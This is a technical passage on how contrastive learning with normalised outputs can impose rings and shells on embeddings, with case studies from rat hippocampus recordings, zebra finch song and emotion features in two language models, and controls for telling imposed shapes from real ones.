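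Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that the supervised contrastive loss, which takes positives from the anchor's class, is lowest when each class collapses to its own corner of a regular simplex centred on the origin. The theorem needs equally common classes, an encoder that can produce any arrangement, and $K \le D + 1$. The similarity between classes follows from the centring. If $K$ unit vectors add up to zero and every pair has similarity $c$, the squared length of the sum is $K + K(K-1)c = 0$, so

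$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The result was checked on a circle with three classes of four points each, moving the points directly without a network. After 100,000 steps the average loss was 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

Ideally, each pair of ten classes would have a similarity of −1/9, or an angle of 96.4°. On a circle, the best arrangement spaces the classes evenly, 36° apart. Their similarities still average −1/9, but they range from 0.81 for neighbours to −1 for opposite classes. On a sphere, ten points can be placed with about 66° between nearest neighbours. Graf and colleagues point out that the loss is much harder to minimise when $K$ exceeds $D + 1$, and their theorem doesn't cover these cases.

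On the ring, each class has two neighbours, which it would not have in the simplex. Ten classes can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and once each class has collapsed to a point, every order gives the same loss. The order may come from the random starting weights. It may also reflect real similarity, since an encoder that hasn't fully separated two classes can lower the loss by putting them side by side, but you can't tell which from the picture alone.

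Vock and colleagues tested how many dimensions ten equidistant classes need by training encoders with different numbers of outputs on the MNIST digits. They gave each pair of images a weight of 1 if both showed the same digit and $e^{-1}$ otherwise. The match with the ideal simplex improved as they added outputs and jumped at nine, where the Procrustes $r^2$ reached about 0.9. The test used straight-line distances and no normalisation, so it confirms the number of dimensions but doesn't show how the digits would crowd on a sphere. A normalised encoder also needs nine outputs for ten equidistant classes if the simplex is centred on the origin. The 26 emotions that Wu and colleagues plotted in three dimensions would need 25 outputs to be equidistant.

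The encoder's last layer can prevent the ideal separation of classes even when there are enough outputs. When Graf and colleagues trained a standard image network with 512 outputs on CIFAR-10, the class centres fell clearly short of that separation. The network's final step replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two embeddings can be more than 90° apart. In an encoder for plotting, the same step would confine the points to a quarter of the circle or an eighth of the sphere.

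Collapse also destroys any shape inside a class. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats this as a defect, because later uses of the embedding may need the lost variation. If the activations for each emotion formed their own ring, an encoder trained to its optimum on emotion labels would reduce the 26 rings to 26 dots. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) lists an infinitely powerful encoder among the standard assumptions behind such results, so a real encoder may keep traces of the rings.

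### When the sphere is the right shape

Normalised outputs can recover a source that does fit, as *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper assumes that every observation comes from a few hidden quantities, called latent variables. For example, the latent variable could be the direction an animal is facing, and the observation the firing of its neurons. The latent variables form a point $z$ on a unit sphere, and an unknown function $g$ turns it into the observation $x = g(z)$. If the points $z$ cover the sphere evenly and the positives cluster around their anchors in the right way, the trained encoder recovers $z$ up to a rotation or reflection.

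The positives must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the latent point of the positive, and a larger $\kappa$ means positives lie closer to their anchors. The proof has three steps.

1. With very many negatives, the loss equals, apart from a constant, the cross-entropy between this distribution and the one the encoder implies, which is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau}$.
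2. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. For outputs of length 1 this requires $\tau = 1/\kappa$, and then every pair of outputs has the same similarity as the corresponding pair of latent points.
3. A map of the sphere that preserves all similarities can only rotate or reflect it.

Attraction and repulsion don't conflict here, because the true arrangement already covers the sphere evenly.

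Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten latent numbers and a random neural network as $g$. To measure recovery, they predicted the latent numbers with a linear function of the contrastive encoder's outputs. This explained 99.4% of the variance in the latent numbers, compared with 67% for a linear function of the raw observations.

Some assumptions matter much more than others, and the exact distribution of the positives matters least. The score stayed above 99.8% when the positives came from other distributions or were ten times as concentrated as assumed in the loss.

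Even coverage matters more. Without it, distances in the plot mix closeness with frequency. Schneider and colleagues show in their supplementary notes that the ideal value of $s/\tau$ is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of positives and negatives for anchor $x$, and $C(x)$ is the same for all its partners. If a state becomes twice as common among the negatives and equally likely as a positive, its ideal similarity to the anchor falls by $\tau\log 2$, or 0.35 at $\tau = 0.5$. Mild unevenness did little damage in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, where the score was still 99.0%. It fell sharply once the latent points were more concentrated overall than the positives were around their anchors, because positives then look just like negatives.

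The function $g$ must also be injective, because no encoder can separate two latent points that give the same observation. The positives also have to carry information about every latent direction. A quantity whose value in the positive is unrelated to its value in the anchor is lost from the embedding. Schneider and colleagues sometimes use this on purpose, for example to remove differences between animals. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited negatives and an encoder that has reached the lowest possible loss. The figure 8 in the tile experiment had not reached that loss.

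For a two- or three-dimensional plot, the most important assumption is that the latent variables lie on a sphere of the same dimension as the output. If they lie on a larger sphere, the encoder must glue distinct points together or tear neighbouring points apart, as it does when it maps a sphere to a circle. If they lie on a circle and $D = 3$, they can't cover the output sphere, and a winding curve may have a lower loss than a faithful flat ring. If they are flat, like a line or a disc, they wrap around the output sphere. The high scores above come from tests of linear recovery that included none of these cases. Those tests always paired spherical latent variables with a normalised encoder of matching dimension, and flat ones with an encoder without spherical normalisation.

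A separate theorem covers flat latent variables. If they fill a convex region evenly, such as an interval or a box, and the loss compares outputs by a suitable distance instead of an angle, the encoder recovers them up to an affine map, which can stretch and shear but not bend. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) presents this theorem alongside the one for hyperspheres. Schneider and colleagues extend both to CEBRA, for positives chosen by time and by label, where the guarantee for cosine similarity still requires latent variables or labels on a hypersphere. It therefore doesn't cover position along a straight track, which is an interval.

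Schneider and colleagues also distinguish recovery from consistency. Embeddings are consistent when two training runs give the same embedding up to a linear map. This requires enough variation in the data and full convergence, but almost no assumptions about how the data arose. A line can wrap into a ring in every run, so agreement between runs doesn't mean the ring is a property of the activations.

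## Rings found in recordings and language models, and their controls

The best-known ring in a contrastive plot comes from the rat recordings that Schneider and colleagues embedded with CEBRA. When they trained the encoder on scrambled labels, they got a shell, so the method doesn't turn every input into a ring. It's harder to say how much of the ring comes from the rats' neurons, because the task was a cycle.

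### Four rats on a straight track

In an earlier study, four rats ran back and forth along a 1.6 m track with water at each end while electrodes recorded neurons in the hippocampus. This part of the brain contains place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. Schneider and colleagues took these recordings and counted each neuron's spikes in 25 ms steps, so the encoder's ten-step window covered 250 ms.

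Each moment's label had three numbers: the rat's position and two indicators for running left or right. Schneider and colleagues trained one encoder with these labels and another with positives chosen only by time. As a control, they trained encoders on shuffled labels, which gave each moment the label of another random moment.

With the real labels and $D = 3$, the points formed a continuous loop that matched the rat's run along the track and back. Pairing by time gave a similar loop, and the shuffled labels gave no visible structure. Schneider and colleagues also tried position, direction and velocity as labels, alone and in pairs. The loss was lowest when they combined position with either direction or velocity.

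### How to count loops in a set of dots

Schneider and colleagues checked the shape with persistent cohomology. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a length and connect every two dots that are no further apart than this. (The growing balls described earlier have a radius of half this length.)
2. Fill in every triangle whose three corners are all connected to each other, and every tetrahedron whose four corners are.
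3. Count the separate pieces, the loops that no triangles fill and the voids that no tetrahedra fill.
4. Increase the length from zero and record when each feature appears and disappears.

For example, four dots lie at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 1.41 apart and opposite dots are 2 apart. When dots up to 1.41 apart are connected, the neighbours form a square with an empty middle, which counts as a loop. When the limit rises to 2, the diagonals also connect, triangles fill the square and the loop disappears.

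If this circle is the equator of a sphere and we add a dot at each pole, each pole is 1.41 from all four dots on the equator, so the square and eight triangles appear together at that length. The triangles cover the square from above and below, so there's no loop, but they enclose a void that lasts until opposite dots connect at 2.

The features appear sooner when there are many dots. The loop of a densely covered circle appears once the dots connect to their neighbours and disappears at about 1.73, the side length of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The void of a densely covered sphere disappears at about 1.63, the edge length of a regular tetrahedron with its corners on the sphere.

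Cohomology also gives each dot an angle around a loop. It assigns a number to every connection, so that the numbers add up to zero around each filled triangle and to one full turn around the loop. Spreading that turn as smoothly as possible over the connections gives the angles. In the rat data, the angles matched the rats' position and direction on the track, so the loop the software found was the one visible in the plot.

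### The ring and the shuffled runs

Schneider and colleagues computed Betti numbers from 1,000 random points in each embedding. They report the Betti numbers of a ring (1,1,0) for embeddings with real labels or time pairing, and of a shell (1,0,1) for embeddings with shuffled labels.

These counts depend on the threshold for how long a feature must last. Schneider and colleagues set it by training 500 encoders on shuffled labels and finding the longest-lasting loop and void among them. They counted a feature of the real embedding only if it lasted longer.

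The threshold works well for loops. When 1,000 dots are spread uniformly at random on a sphere, loops form only around chance holes, the largest typically about 0.4 across. By a rough estimate, even the longest-lasting loop in 500 such runs should last for less than 0.4 on the length scale, compared with about 1.7 for the loop of a full ring.

Comparison with shuffled embeddings works less well for voids. If the shuffled embeddings are shells, nearly all of them have a void that lasts about as long as a void on a sphere can. A real embedding that was also a shell would rarely have a void that outlasted the longest of 500, so the rule would usually count no void in it. The 0 at the end of 1,1,0 is therefore weak evidence that there is no void. The 1 in the middle still rules out an evenly covered shell, which has no lasting loop, but it can't distinguish a thin ring from a wide band around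 the sphere.

The loss does not favour a shell when the labels are scrambled. A positive is then no more like its anchor than any other sample, so attraction acts equally on all pairs. With many negatives, the loss in CEBRA's form is lowest when every sample maps to the same point, where it equals $\log n$ for $n$ negatives. With the 512 negatives used for the rats, the loss is 6.24 at a single point and about 6.40 for an even shell at $\tau = 1$.

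Schneider and colleagues note that training doesn't usually reach this collapsed state, because the random starting weights scatter the points. An encoder may also memorise some of the scrambled pairs if the scrambling stays the same throughout training. The control's shell therefore depends partly on the training run, and a different encoder might produce another shape.

Schneider and colleagues also varied the number of outputs from 3 to 64, and they report counts of 1,1,0 for 3, 8 and 16 outputs. With eight outputs, an evenly covered sphere would give 1,0,0, because its only hole is seven-dimensional. More outputs also give an open line more room to keep its ends apart, so finding the loop at 8 and 16 outputs makes it less likely that a cramped output space forced the ends together.

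Temperature affected how the plots looked more than how well they agreed between rats. Schneider and colleagues show plots for temperatures from 0.1 to 3.21 but describe the loop count only for a temperature of 1.

### Reading the rat's position from the plot

Schneider and colleagues tested how much information the points contained by predicting the rat's position from each point's nearest neighbours, using parts of the recording kept out of training.

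| Labels in training | $R^2$ for position | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and direction | 73.35% | 5.8 cm |
| Shuffled | −49.90% | 44.7 cm |

An $R^2$ of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average position. If the rat is equally likely to be anywhere on the track, a random guess has a median error of about 47 cm, so the shuffled encoder performed roughly at chance. Schneider and colleagues attributed these figures to the three-dimensional embedding in the *Nature* article, but to an embedding with 32 outputs in the preprint.

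The low error is good evidence that the neurons' activity contains the rat's position, but it is little evidence about the shape of the plot. If you cut the ring at one end of the track and bent it into a horseshoe, each point would keep almost all its neighbours and the error would hardly change.

### Where the loop could come from

If the neurons' activity depended only on position, it would retrace its path when the rat turned round, and the points would form a line. They form a ring only if the activity differs between the two directions in the middle of the track and becomes similar at the ends. The ring therefore reflects how the neurons' activity depends on direction, which agrees with what neuroscientists already knew about the hippocampus.

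However, the ring doesn't show that the neurons map space. The rats ran out, turned, ran back and turned again, so any signal that goes through one smooth cycle per round trip would give the same Betti numbers. On this track, position and direction together are equivalent to the phase of the round trip, so the experiment can't separate the two.

The choice of positives also contributes to the ring. The three-number labels form two parallel lines, one for each direction, which are as far apart at the ends of the track as in the middle, so the labels alone don't form a loop. But training on them rewards the encoder for separating the two directions, which a ring requires. A ring also requires the lines to join at the ends, and this probably comes from the activity, which changes gradually as the rat turns.

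With time pairing, an anchor just before a turn can have a positive just after it, so attraction joins the outward and return runs at both ends. No label separates the two directions, so the encoder can separate them only if the activity differs between them. Repulsion then exaggerates any difference, because two separate paths cover more of the sphere than one path used twice. The time-based ring is therefore better evidence that the activity depends on direction, but its width doesn't measure how strongly.

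The shuffled control can't settle this, because shuffling removes the link between activity and labels, along with any path through the labels that the encoder could follow. The control therefore shows only what the encoder does without such a path.

In their synthetic benchmark, Schneider and colleagues embedded data from a known open curve, one period of a sine wave with some noise. They compared outputs by straight-line distance in this test and didn't normalise them, so it doesn't show whether constraining the outputs to a sphere would have closed the curve.

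They made a more direct comparison with recordings from a monkey that moved its hand in eight directions. They embedded these data on a sphere with cosine similarity and again without normalisation, and show the two plots side by side. However, their loop counts cover only the rats. The monkey data also show that a normalised encoder can leave some paths open. In a four-output embedding, the monkey's own movements gave paths with a clear start and end, while movements caused by a push on its arm gave continuous ones.

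### An open line that passes as a ring

An open line can easily pass a loop test. The balance of attraction and repulsion can lead an encoder to stretch the line around a circle, leaving a gap between its ends. If the circle has radius 1 and the gap is 18°, the ends are $2\sin 9° \approx 0.31$ apart. Once the connection length reaches 0.31, the ends connect and a loop appears. The loop disappears when the length reaches $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, the same length as for a complete ring.

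The false loop therefore lasts for 1.42. A complete ring of 1,000 random dots has chance gaps of up to about 3°, and its loop lasts for about 1.69. The false loop lasts 84% as long as the real one and several times longer than any loop we'd expect on an evenly covered shell. A threshold based on shuffled runs wouldn't reject the false loop.

The following table applies the same calculation to the lines from earlier, on a circle at $\tau = 0.5$.

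| Offset between positives | Gap | Loop appears at | Loop lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85° | about 0.05 | about 1.7 |
| 5% | 17° | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| 10% | about 50° | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 20% | about 170° | never | – |

For the 1% offset, the gap between the ends of the line is smaller than the gaps that occur by chance between 1,000 dots, so no analysis of the dots' positions could find the ends. In general, a loop appears whenever the gap is smaller than 120°. If the gap is larger, triangles fill the middle before the ends can connect.

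This makes a loop count of one almost meaningless in two dimensions. With $D = 2$ and normalised outputs, the count is one unless the points leave a gap of at least 120° somewhere. Even four or more separate clusters give a count of one if they are fairly evenly spaced. If shuffled embeddings also go all the way round the circle, a threshold set from them may reject even a genuine ring.

The same problem occurs with discs and shells in three dimensions. If an encoder stretches a disc over the sphere and leaves a hole 40° across, the hole fills at a length of about 0.59. A void then appears and lasts until a length of 1.63, although a disc has no void.

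### A ring from birdsong

Gao (2024), in *neuro2voc*, a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, found a second ring in recordings from one zebra finch. Gao used CEBRA to embed the activity of 75 neurons with $D = 3$, using the seven syllables of the bird's song as labels. Gao kept only the activity during singing, divided it into 10 ms steps, and shuffled the order of the syllables before training. The points still formed a circular pattern, with the syllables in the order the bird sings them.

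This ring came from data described as "shuffled", but Gao may have moved whole syllables around, each with its own activity and label, or may have separated the labels from the activity. Only the second would be comparable to the control with the rats, and a ring in that case would suggest that the method had imposed it.

The classification results help distinguish these. Gao trained standard classifiers to identify the syllable from a single embedded point. The next table gives each encoder's best accuracy at three values of a setting called the offset.

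| Training | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, original order | 36.2% | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Labels, shuffled by syllable | 36.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Labels, shuffled by single sample | 25.6% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| Time only | 27.4% | 26.5% | 25.5% |

Three syllables make up 80% of the samples, so always guessing the most common one would be right at least 27% of the time. The encoder trained on individually shuffled samples did no better than this, as we'd expect if its labels had lost their link to the activity. The encoder behind the circular plot reached 64.2% accuracy. At an offset of 1, it was as accurate as the encoder trained on the original order. The link between activity and labels therefore seems to have survived, and the circular plot isn't a null control.

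Reordering whole syllables may have changed very little. If CEBRA treats the syllables as categories, their order doesn't affect which positives it selects. Order matters only when the encoder's input window extends into a neighbouring syllable. This could explain the drop from 75.7% to 64.2%, since in the original order the neighbours help to identify the syllable.

The order of syllables around the circle could also come from the activity. Gao notes that the activity preparing one syllable may overlap with the activity for the next. The end of each syllable would then resemble the beginning of the next, even after Gao had moved them apart, and a continuous encoder would tend to put them side by side. A bird that repeats its song goes through a cycle, as the rats do. Gao also concludes that the circle reflects the transitions between syllables.

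The evidence for the circle itself is weaker than in the rat study. Gao judged the pattern by eye and didn't count loops, and a shell seen from one side also has a dense circular rim. In the rat study, a label-free embedding supported the label-guided one, but Gao's time-only encoder stayed at chance and so gives no such support. The best comparison would be the plot from the individually shuffled samples, but Gao discusses only the accuracy for those samples, not the shape of the plot.

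### Emotion words in two language models

Wu and colleagues applied CEBRA to the activations of language models and claim that pleasantness and intensity (valence and arousal in psychology) organise the models' representation of emotion. They don't claim to have found a ring or a shell, but part of their evidence is a three-dimensional CEBRA plot, so the same question arises about how much of the plot comes from the method.

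They studied Google's Gemma2-9B-IT and Meta's Llama3-8B-IT in English and Chinese. For each word, they ran the activations at one layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, to find which features were active. They kept those that were active for words closely tied to the 26 emotions.

| Model and layer | English features | Chinese features |
|---|---|---|
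| Gemma2-9B-IT, layer 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 |
| Llama3-8B-IT, layer 7 | 13,107 | 16,886 |

Wu and colleagues used the emotion labels to train CEBRA for 50,000 steps on the 9,215 English words and on 6,780 Chinese ones. They then compared the three coordinates with people's ratings of valence and arousal, available for 7,178 of the English words and 3,319 of the Chinese ones. Every coordinate correlated with both ratings ($P < 0.001$ after correction for multiple tests).

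With so many words, even a weak correlation passes this test. If the correction covers all 24 combinations of coordinate, rating, language and model, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough for the English words and about 0.07 for the Chinese ones. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variance. We therefore can't judge how strong the pattern is from the $P$ value alone, and Wu and colleagues give the sizes of the correlations only in a chart.

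The test also treats the words as independent, but training on emotion labels moves all the words for one emotion together. Suppose CEBRA placed 26 tight clusters of equal size at random on the sphere, and half of the variation in valence lay between emotions. The typical chance correlation between valence and a coordinate would then be about 0.14. In English, the correlation would pass the 0.05 mark by chance about seven times in ten.

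All 24 cases would still be unlikely to pass by luck, so the plots probably place emotions of similar valence near each other, as Wu and colleagues also saw when they coloured the points. But the reported $P$ values make this seem much more certain than it is.

The three coordinates' correlations with valence are not separate findings, because the loss ignores rotations and the directions of the axes are therefore arbitrary. If valence increased along a single direction, all three coordinates would correlate with it for almost any rotation. If that direction were at equal angles to the three axes, a perfect correlation along it in an evenly spread cloud would appear as a correlation of 0.58 with each coordinate.

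A sphere also suits valence and arousal poorly if they vary independently. The ratings then fill a flat region, and wrapping it around a sphere can bring its edges together on the far side, as happens with a disc's rim. Words with opposite extreme ratings could become neighbours.

Wu and colleagues tested the emotional structure of the features before they used CEBRA. A simple classifier identified the emotion of English words from Gemma's features with 68% accuracy, and shuffling the emotion labels 1,000 times showed that chance couldn't explain this. They also predicted people's ratings directly from the features. Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion sets predicted the ratings much better than features in neither. These results don't depend on a sphere and are stronger evidence for the main claim than the plot is.

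For the CEBRA step, Wu and colleagues report no control with shuffled emotion labels, straight-line distances or a different number of outputs. Their tests are evidence that the features contain emotional information, but they don't show how much of its arrangement in the plot comes from the labels or the sphere.

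## How to tell an imposed ring from one in the data

A researcher who sees a ring in a contrastive plot can check it by retraining the encoder under changed conditions. Examining the original activations, or altering them while the model is running, takes more work. Each check rules out a different explanation, so passing one isn't enough to show that the ring is in the data.

### A known line, disc and loop

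The easiest check uses artificial data. The researcher generates points along a line, over a filled disc and around a closed loop, each with as many points as the real data. The researcher then multiplies the coordinates by a random matrix to put each shape into 4,096 dimensions, and adds noise to make it more realistic. Finally, the researcher trains a separate encoder on each shape, with the same output dimension, temperature, pairing rule, batch size and number of steps as for the real activations.

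If the line forms the same kind of ring as the activations, the ring isn't evidence that the activations form a loop. This is likely with two normalised outputs, and the disc may well form a ring too. The check is more informative with three outputs, because the line has room to keep its ends apart.

Colouring the points can reveal structure that the ring's shape hides. When the wrapped line is coloured by position, the colours change gradually around the ring except at one seam, where the two ends of the line meet. When the disc's ring is coloured by distance from the disc's centre, each short stretch contains the full range of colours. The researcher can colour a plot of real data by time or by a label and look for a similar seam or mixing.

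Artificial shapes may be too clean, and an encoder that handles them well may do worse on real activations. A variant of the check uses the real data instead. The researcher deletes all the activations from a quarter of the ring, which leaves a known gap, and trains a new encoder on the rest. If the new plot is a complete ring again, these settings close gaps of that size, and the original ring could have come from an open path. When pairing by time, the researcher must also drop any pair that spans the deleted stretch, or attraction will pull the two sides of the cut together.

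### Scrambled labels and scrambled time

Schneider and colleagues' shuffled control rules out an encoder that makes a ring from any input. It doesn't distinguish a loop in the data from a line that the encoder wraps into a ring, because both give a ring only when the data are in their true order.

Shifting the labels is a stricter control. The researcher moves all the labels along by the same number of time steps, wrapping those that run off the end of the recording back to the beginning. The labels still follow the same path, including any cycle in it, but no longer match the activations. If the encoder still produces a ring, it has probably memorised the labels. The researcher can check this by embedding a part of the recording that the encoder didn't train on, because memorised labels don't help there.

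A shift can fail to break the link when the behaviour repeats. If a rat runs back and forth at a steady pace, a shift of one round trip gives most moments almost the right label, so the researcher needs many random shifts. Even if the labels are irrelevant, the real embedding has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the longest-lasting loop when compared with 19 shifted ones, so a test at the usual 5% level needs at least 19 shifts.

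An encoder that pairs moments by time uses no labels, so shifting labels can't serve as a control. Scrambling the order of the moments removes the link between neighbours but also the smoothness of the path, and smoothness alone can produce a ring. A better comparison is artificial activity that drifts as smoothly as the real activity but never returns to its starting point.

### More outputs, with every coordinate counted

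A ring that appears only because two or three outputs leave too little room should open when the encoder has more outputs. To test this, a researcher can train encoders with, say, 3, 8 and 16 outputs and compute the Betti numbers from all the coordinates, as Schneider and colleagues did for the rats. Plotting three of the eight coordinates isn't enough, because the ends of an open path can be far apart in the other five and still meet in the plot.

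A loop that lasts at every output dimension counts in favour of a loop in the activations. However, the length of time it lasts can change for reasons unrelated to the data, because a real loop can bend into the extra dimensions. With four outputs, for example, a loop could follow the curve

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$$

This curve's repulsion term at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.56, compared with 0.82 for a flat ring, so training with small offsets favours it. Opposite points on the curve are 1.41 apart, compared with 2 on a flat ring. Software that connects nearby points will therefore link them across the middle at a shorter distance, and may report a loop that persists over a smaller range of distances. Training on the known line and the known loop at each output dimension gives the researcher a fair basis for comparison.

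### Longer offsets and other temperatures

Changing the offset between positives shows more directly whether the data form a line or a loop. Earlier calculations showed that when a line is embedded on a circle, a gap opens between its ends as the offset grows. On a loop, which has no ends, if the positive lies a fraction $\delta$ of the way round, the angle between positives averages $360° \times \delta$ however the encoder spaces the points, so a gap can't bring the pairs closer together on average.

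At $\tau = 0.5$, an offset of 10% should therefore leave a gap of about 50° in a wrapped line but none in a loop. In the story of twenty sentences, a 10% offset pairs each sentence with the one two sentences later. Much longer offsets aren't useful, because even a real loop should fold up or collapse. At 20%, for example, a full ring has a loss of 0.21, compared with 0 for a single point.

This check can mislead when the activations don't move steadily. If the model passes quickly through part of a loop, few points lie there and the ring may look open. Long offsets can also pair activations that have too little in common for the encoder to learn from. In a 15,000-token response, for example, a 10% offset pairs activations 1,500 tokens apart.

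Varying the temperature is a weaker test of whether a ring is closed, because it has much less effect on the gap in a wrapped line. It is more useful for finding groups. If a smooth ring breaks into separate arcs at a higher temperature, it may contain clusters that strong local repulsion had spread out.

### Dropping the circle

Comparing outputs by straight-line distance removes the circle. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022) did this in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* because they wanted a two-dimensional map of a photograph collection, and cosine similarity with two outputs would have confined the photographs to a circle. Their method, t-SimCNE, adapts SimCLR, a standard contrastive method for images that usually has 128 outputs.

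t-SimCNE replaces InfoNCE's similarity $e^{s/\tau}$ with the Cauchy kernel $1/(1+d^2)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two outputs and $d$ is the distance between them. The plotting method t-SNE uses the same kernel. Removing only the normalisation from InfoNCE would have given the Gaussian kernel $e^{-d^2/(2\tau)}$. The two kernels differ most at long range. At a distance of 3 and $\tau = 0.5$, the Gaussian kernel is about 0.0001 and the Cauchy kernel is 0.1, so distant points still repel each other noticeably under the Cauchy kernel, which helps push groups apart.

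Böhm and colleagues scored each plot by how accurately they could predict a test photograph's category from its 15 nearest neighbours. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, is the harder test. An epoch is one pass through the photographs.

| Similarity | Outputs | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3 | 1,000 | 74.0% | 15.7% |
| Straight-line | 2 | 1,000 | 80.0% | 33.2% |
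| Straight-line | 2 | 5,000 | 87.0% | – |
| Straight-line, after cosine pretraining | 2 | 1,500 | 90.1% | 46.7% |
| Straight-line, after straight-line pretraining | 2 | 1,500 | 89.4% | 51.1% |
| Cosine | 128 | 1,000 | 91.1% | 58.0% |

The plane did better than the sphere after the same number of epochs, even though both surfaces are two-dimensional. We can't attribute the whole difference to normalisation, because the kernel changed too. Vock and colleagues' experiment with stroke thickness changed only the similarity measure, so it is a cleaner test of how embedding on a circle affects data that vary along a line.

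Böhm and colleagues pretrained the network with 128 outputs for 1,000 epochs. They then replaced its last layer with a two-output layer, trained only that layer for 50 epochs, and trained the whole network for another 450. A shorter version of this schedule, with 1,000 epochs in total, reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.0% for training in two dimensions from the start. Much of the plane's lower score when trained from the start therefore came from difficult training rather than from having only two dimensions. They report no pretrained version of the sphere, which might also have improved.

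Like the position error for the rats, these scores are little evidence about the shape of a plot, because they depend only on near neighbours. Testing a ring requires looking at the new plot itself. A ring with an empty middle is better evidence if the encoder could place points anywhere in the plane than if it was restricted to a circle, because in the plane it could have filled the middle or left the path open.

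A missing ring is harder to interpret. When Böhm and colleagues trained in two dimensions without pretraining, many clusters seemed unable to break apart. Repeated runs of their full method gave similar clusters in different arrangements, and they note that methods of this family are unreliable for large-scale layout. A real loop could therefore come out in pieces. Training the same way on data with a known loop would show how often this happens.

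The choice of positive pairs also affects embeddings that aren't confined to a circle. In *Self-supervised Visualisation of Medical Image Datasets* (2024), Nwabufo, Böhm and colleagues applied t-SimCNE to five collections of medical images and added rotations to the random alterations that create positive pairs. Rotating a blood cell doesn't change its type, and for images of blood cells from patients with and without leukaemia, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 86.3% to 95.1%. Ordinary photographs have a right way up, and adding quarter turns and vertical flips for CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy from 89% to 76%.

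Pairing an image with its rotated copy trains the encoder to ignore the angle. If the only loop in a dataset came from rotation, as with the L-shaped tile described earlier, this pairing rule would remove the loop from the plot. A loop that disappears under a new pairing rule may therefore still exist in the data, so the researcher has to check which differences the new rule trains the encoder to ignore.

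### Other spaces impose other shapes

Unlike the plane, many output spaces have a built-in loop. In *Torus Embeddings*, Stowell (2026) divides the outputs into pairs and normalises each pair separately. With four outputs, each pair gives a point on its own circle, and the two circles together make a torus. For example, the raw output (3, 4, 6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), which Stowell multiplies by 0.71 so that the total length is 1. If the outputs cover the torus evenly, the Betti numbers are 1, 2, 1 whatever the data are.

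The aim was efficient storage. Whole numbers in a computer usually wrap round to zero when they pass their maximum, so a list of them describes a position on a torus. Stowell points out that normalising to a hypersphere is also "a change of topology", not just an engineering detail.

On CIFAR-100, the hypersphere generally gave the best results and the torus came close. On recordings of birdsong, the hypersphere was better with 128 outputs and the torus slightly better with 16. Encoders can perform about equally well on surfaces with different numbers of loops, so high accuracy doesn't show that an encoder's surface has the same shape as its data.

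Some methods are designed to produce a cloud with no loops. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) train an encoder to predict the embedding of one view of an image from another, without negatives. A second loss term pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve of the same width in every direction. In two dimensions this is a round cloud, densest at the centre, with the Betti numbers of a disc.

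The same Gaussian distribution looks more like a shell when there are many outputs. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) separates a Gaussian vector into a direction, which is uniform on the sphere, and an independent length, which concentrates around $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ outputs. For $d = 256$, the typical length is 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7. For $d = 2$, it is about 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.66, so points also fill the middle.

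An encoder may not reach the shape its loss is designed to produce. Das and Chaudhari took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates each, confined them to a 32-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to lower the Gaussian term. The statistical test behind the term then accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian, even though they left half the dimensions unused. In trained LeJEPA encoders, they also found that an embedding's length depends on its direction, with shorter embeddings for ambiguous images. The embeddings therefore have to be measured to find out what a method has imposed, because the formula alone is not reliable evidence.

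### What "optimal" means for a uniform sphere

A uniform sphere can be a good choice for prediction. Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, proved that it minimises the worst-case bias of three predictors that take the embeddings as input:

- linear ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the coordinates and penalises large weights
- $k$-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the values of nearby points
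- kernel ridge regression with the kernel $e^{\kappa x\cdot y}$, which compares embeddings in much the same way as InfoNCE.

Bias is the average error that remains over many random training sets, and the worst case is taken over a defined class of quantities to predict. Balestriero and LeCun got a different answer, the Gaussian, by considering only distributions that fill ordinary space. Nicollier and colleagues also allow distributions on curved surfaces, but their guarantee doesn't cover neural networks that learn new features from the embeddings, or further training of the encoder.

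The experiments don't consistently favour one shape. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a linear classifier reached 61.0% accuracy with the spherical method and 59.2% with LeJEPA, in a single training run of each. On ImageNet-100, with a different network and four runs, LeJEPA did better, with 72.5% against 71.2%. It also did better on Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images, with 75.0% against 72.1%.

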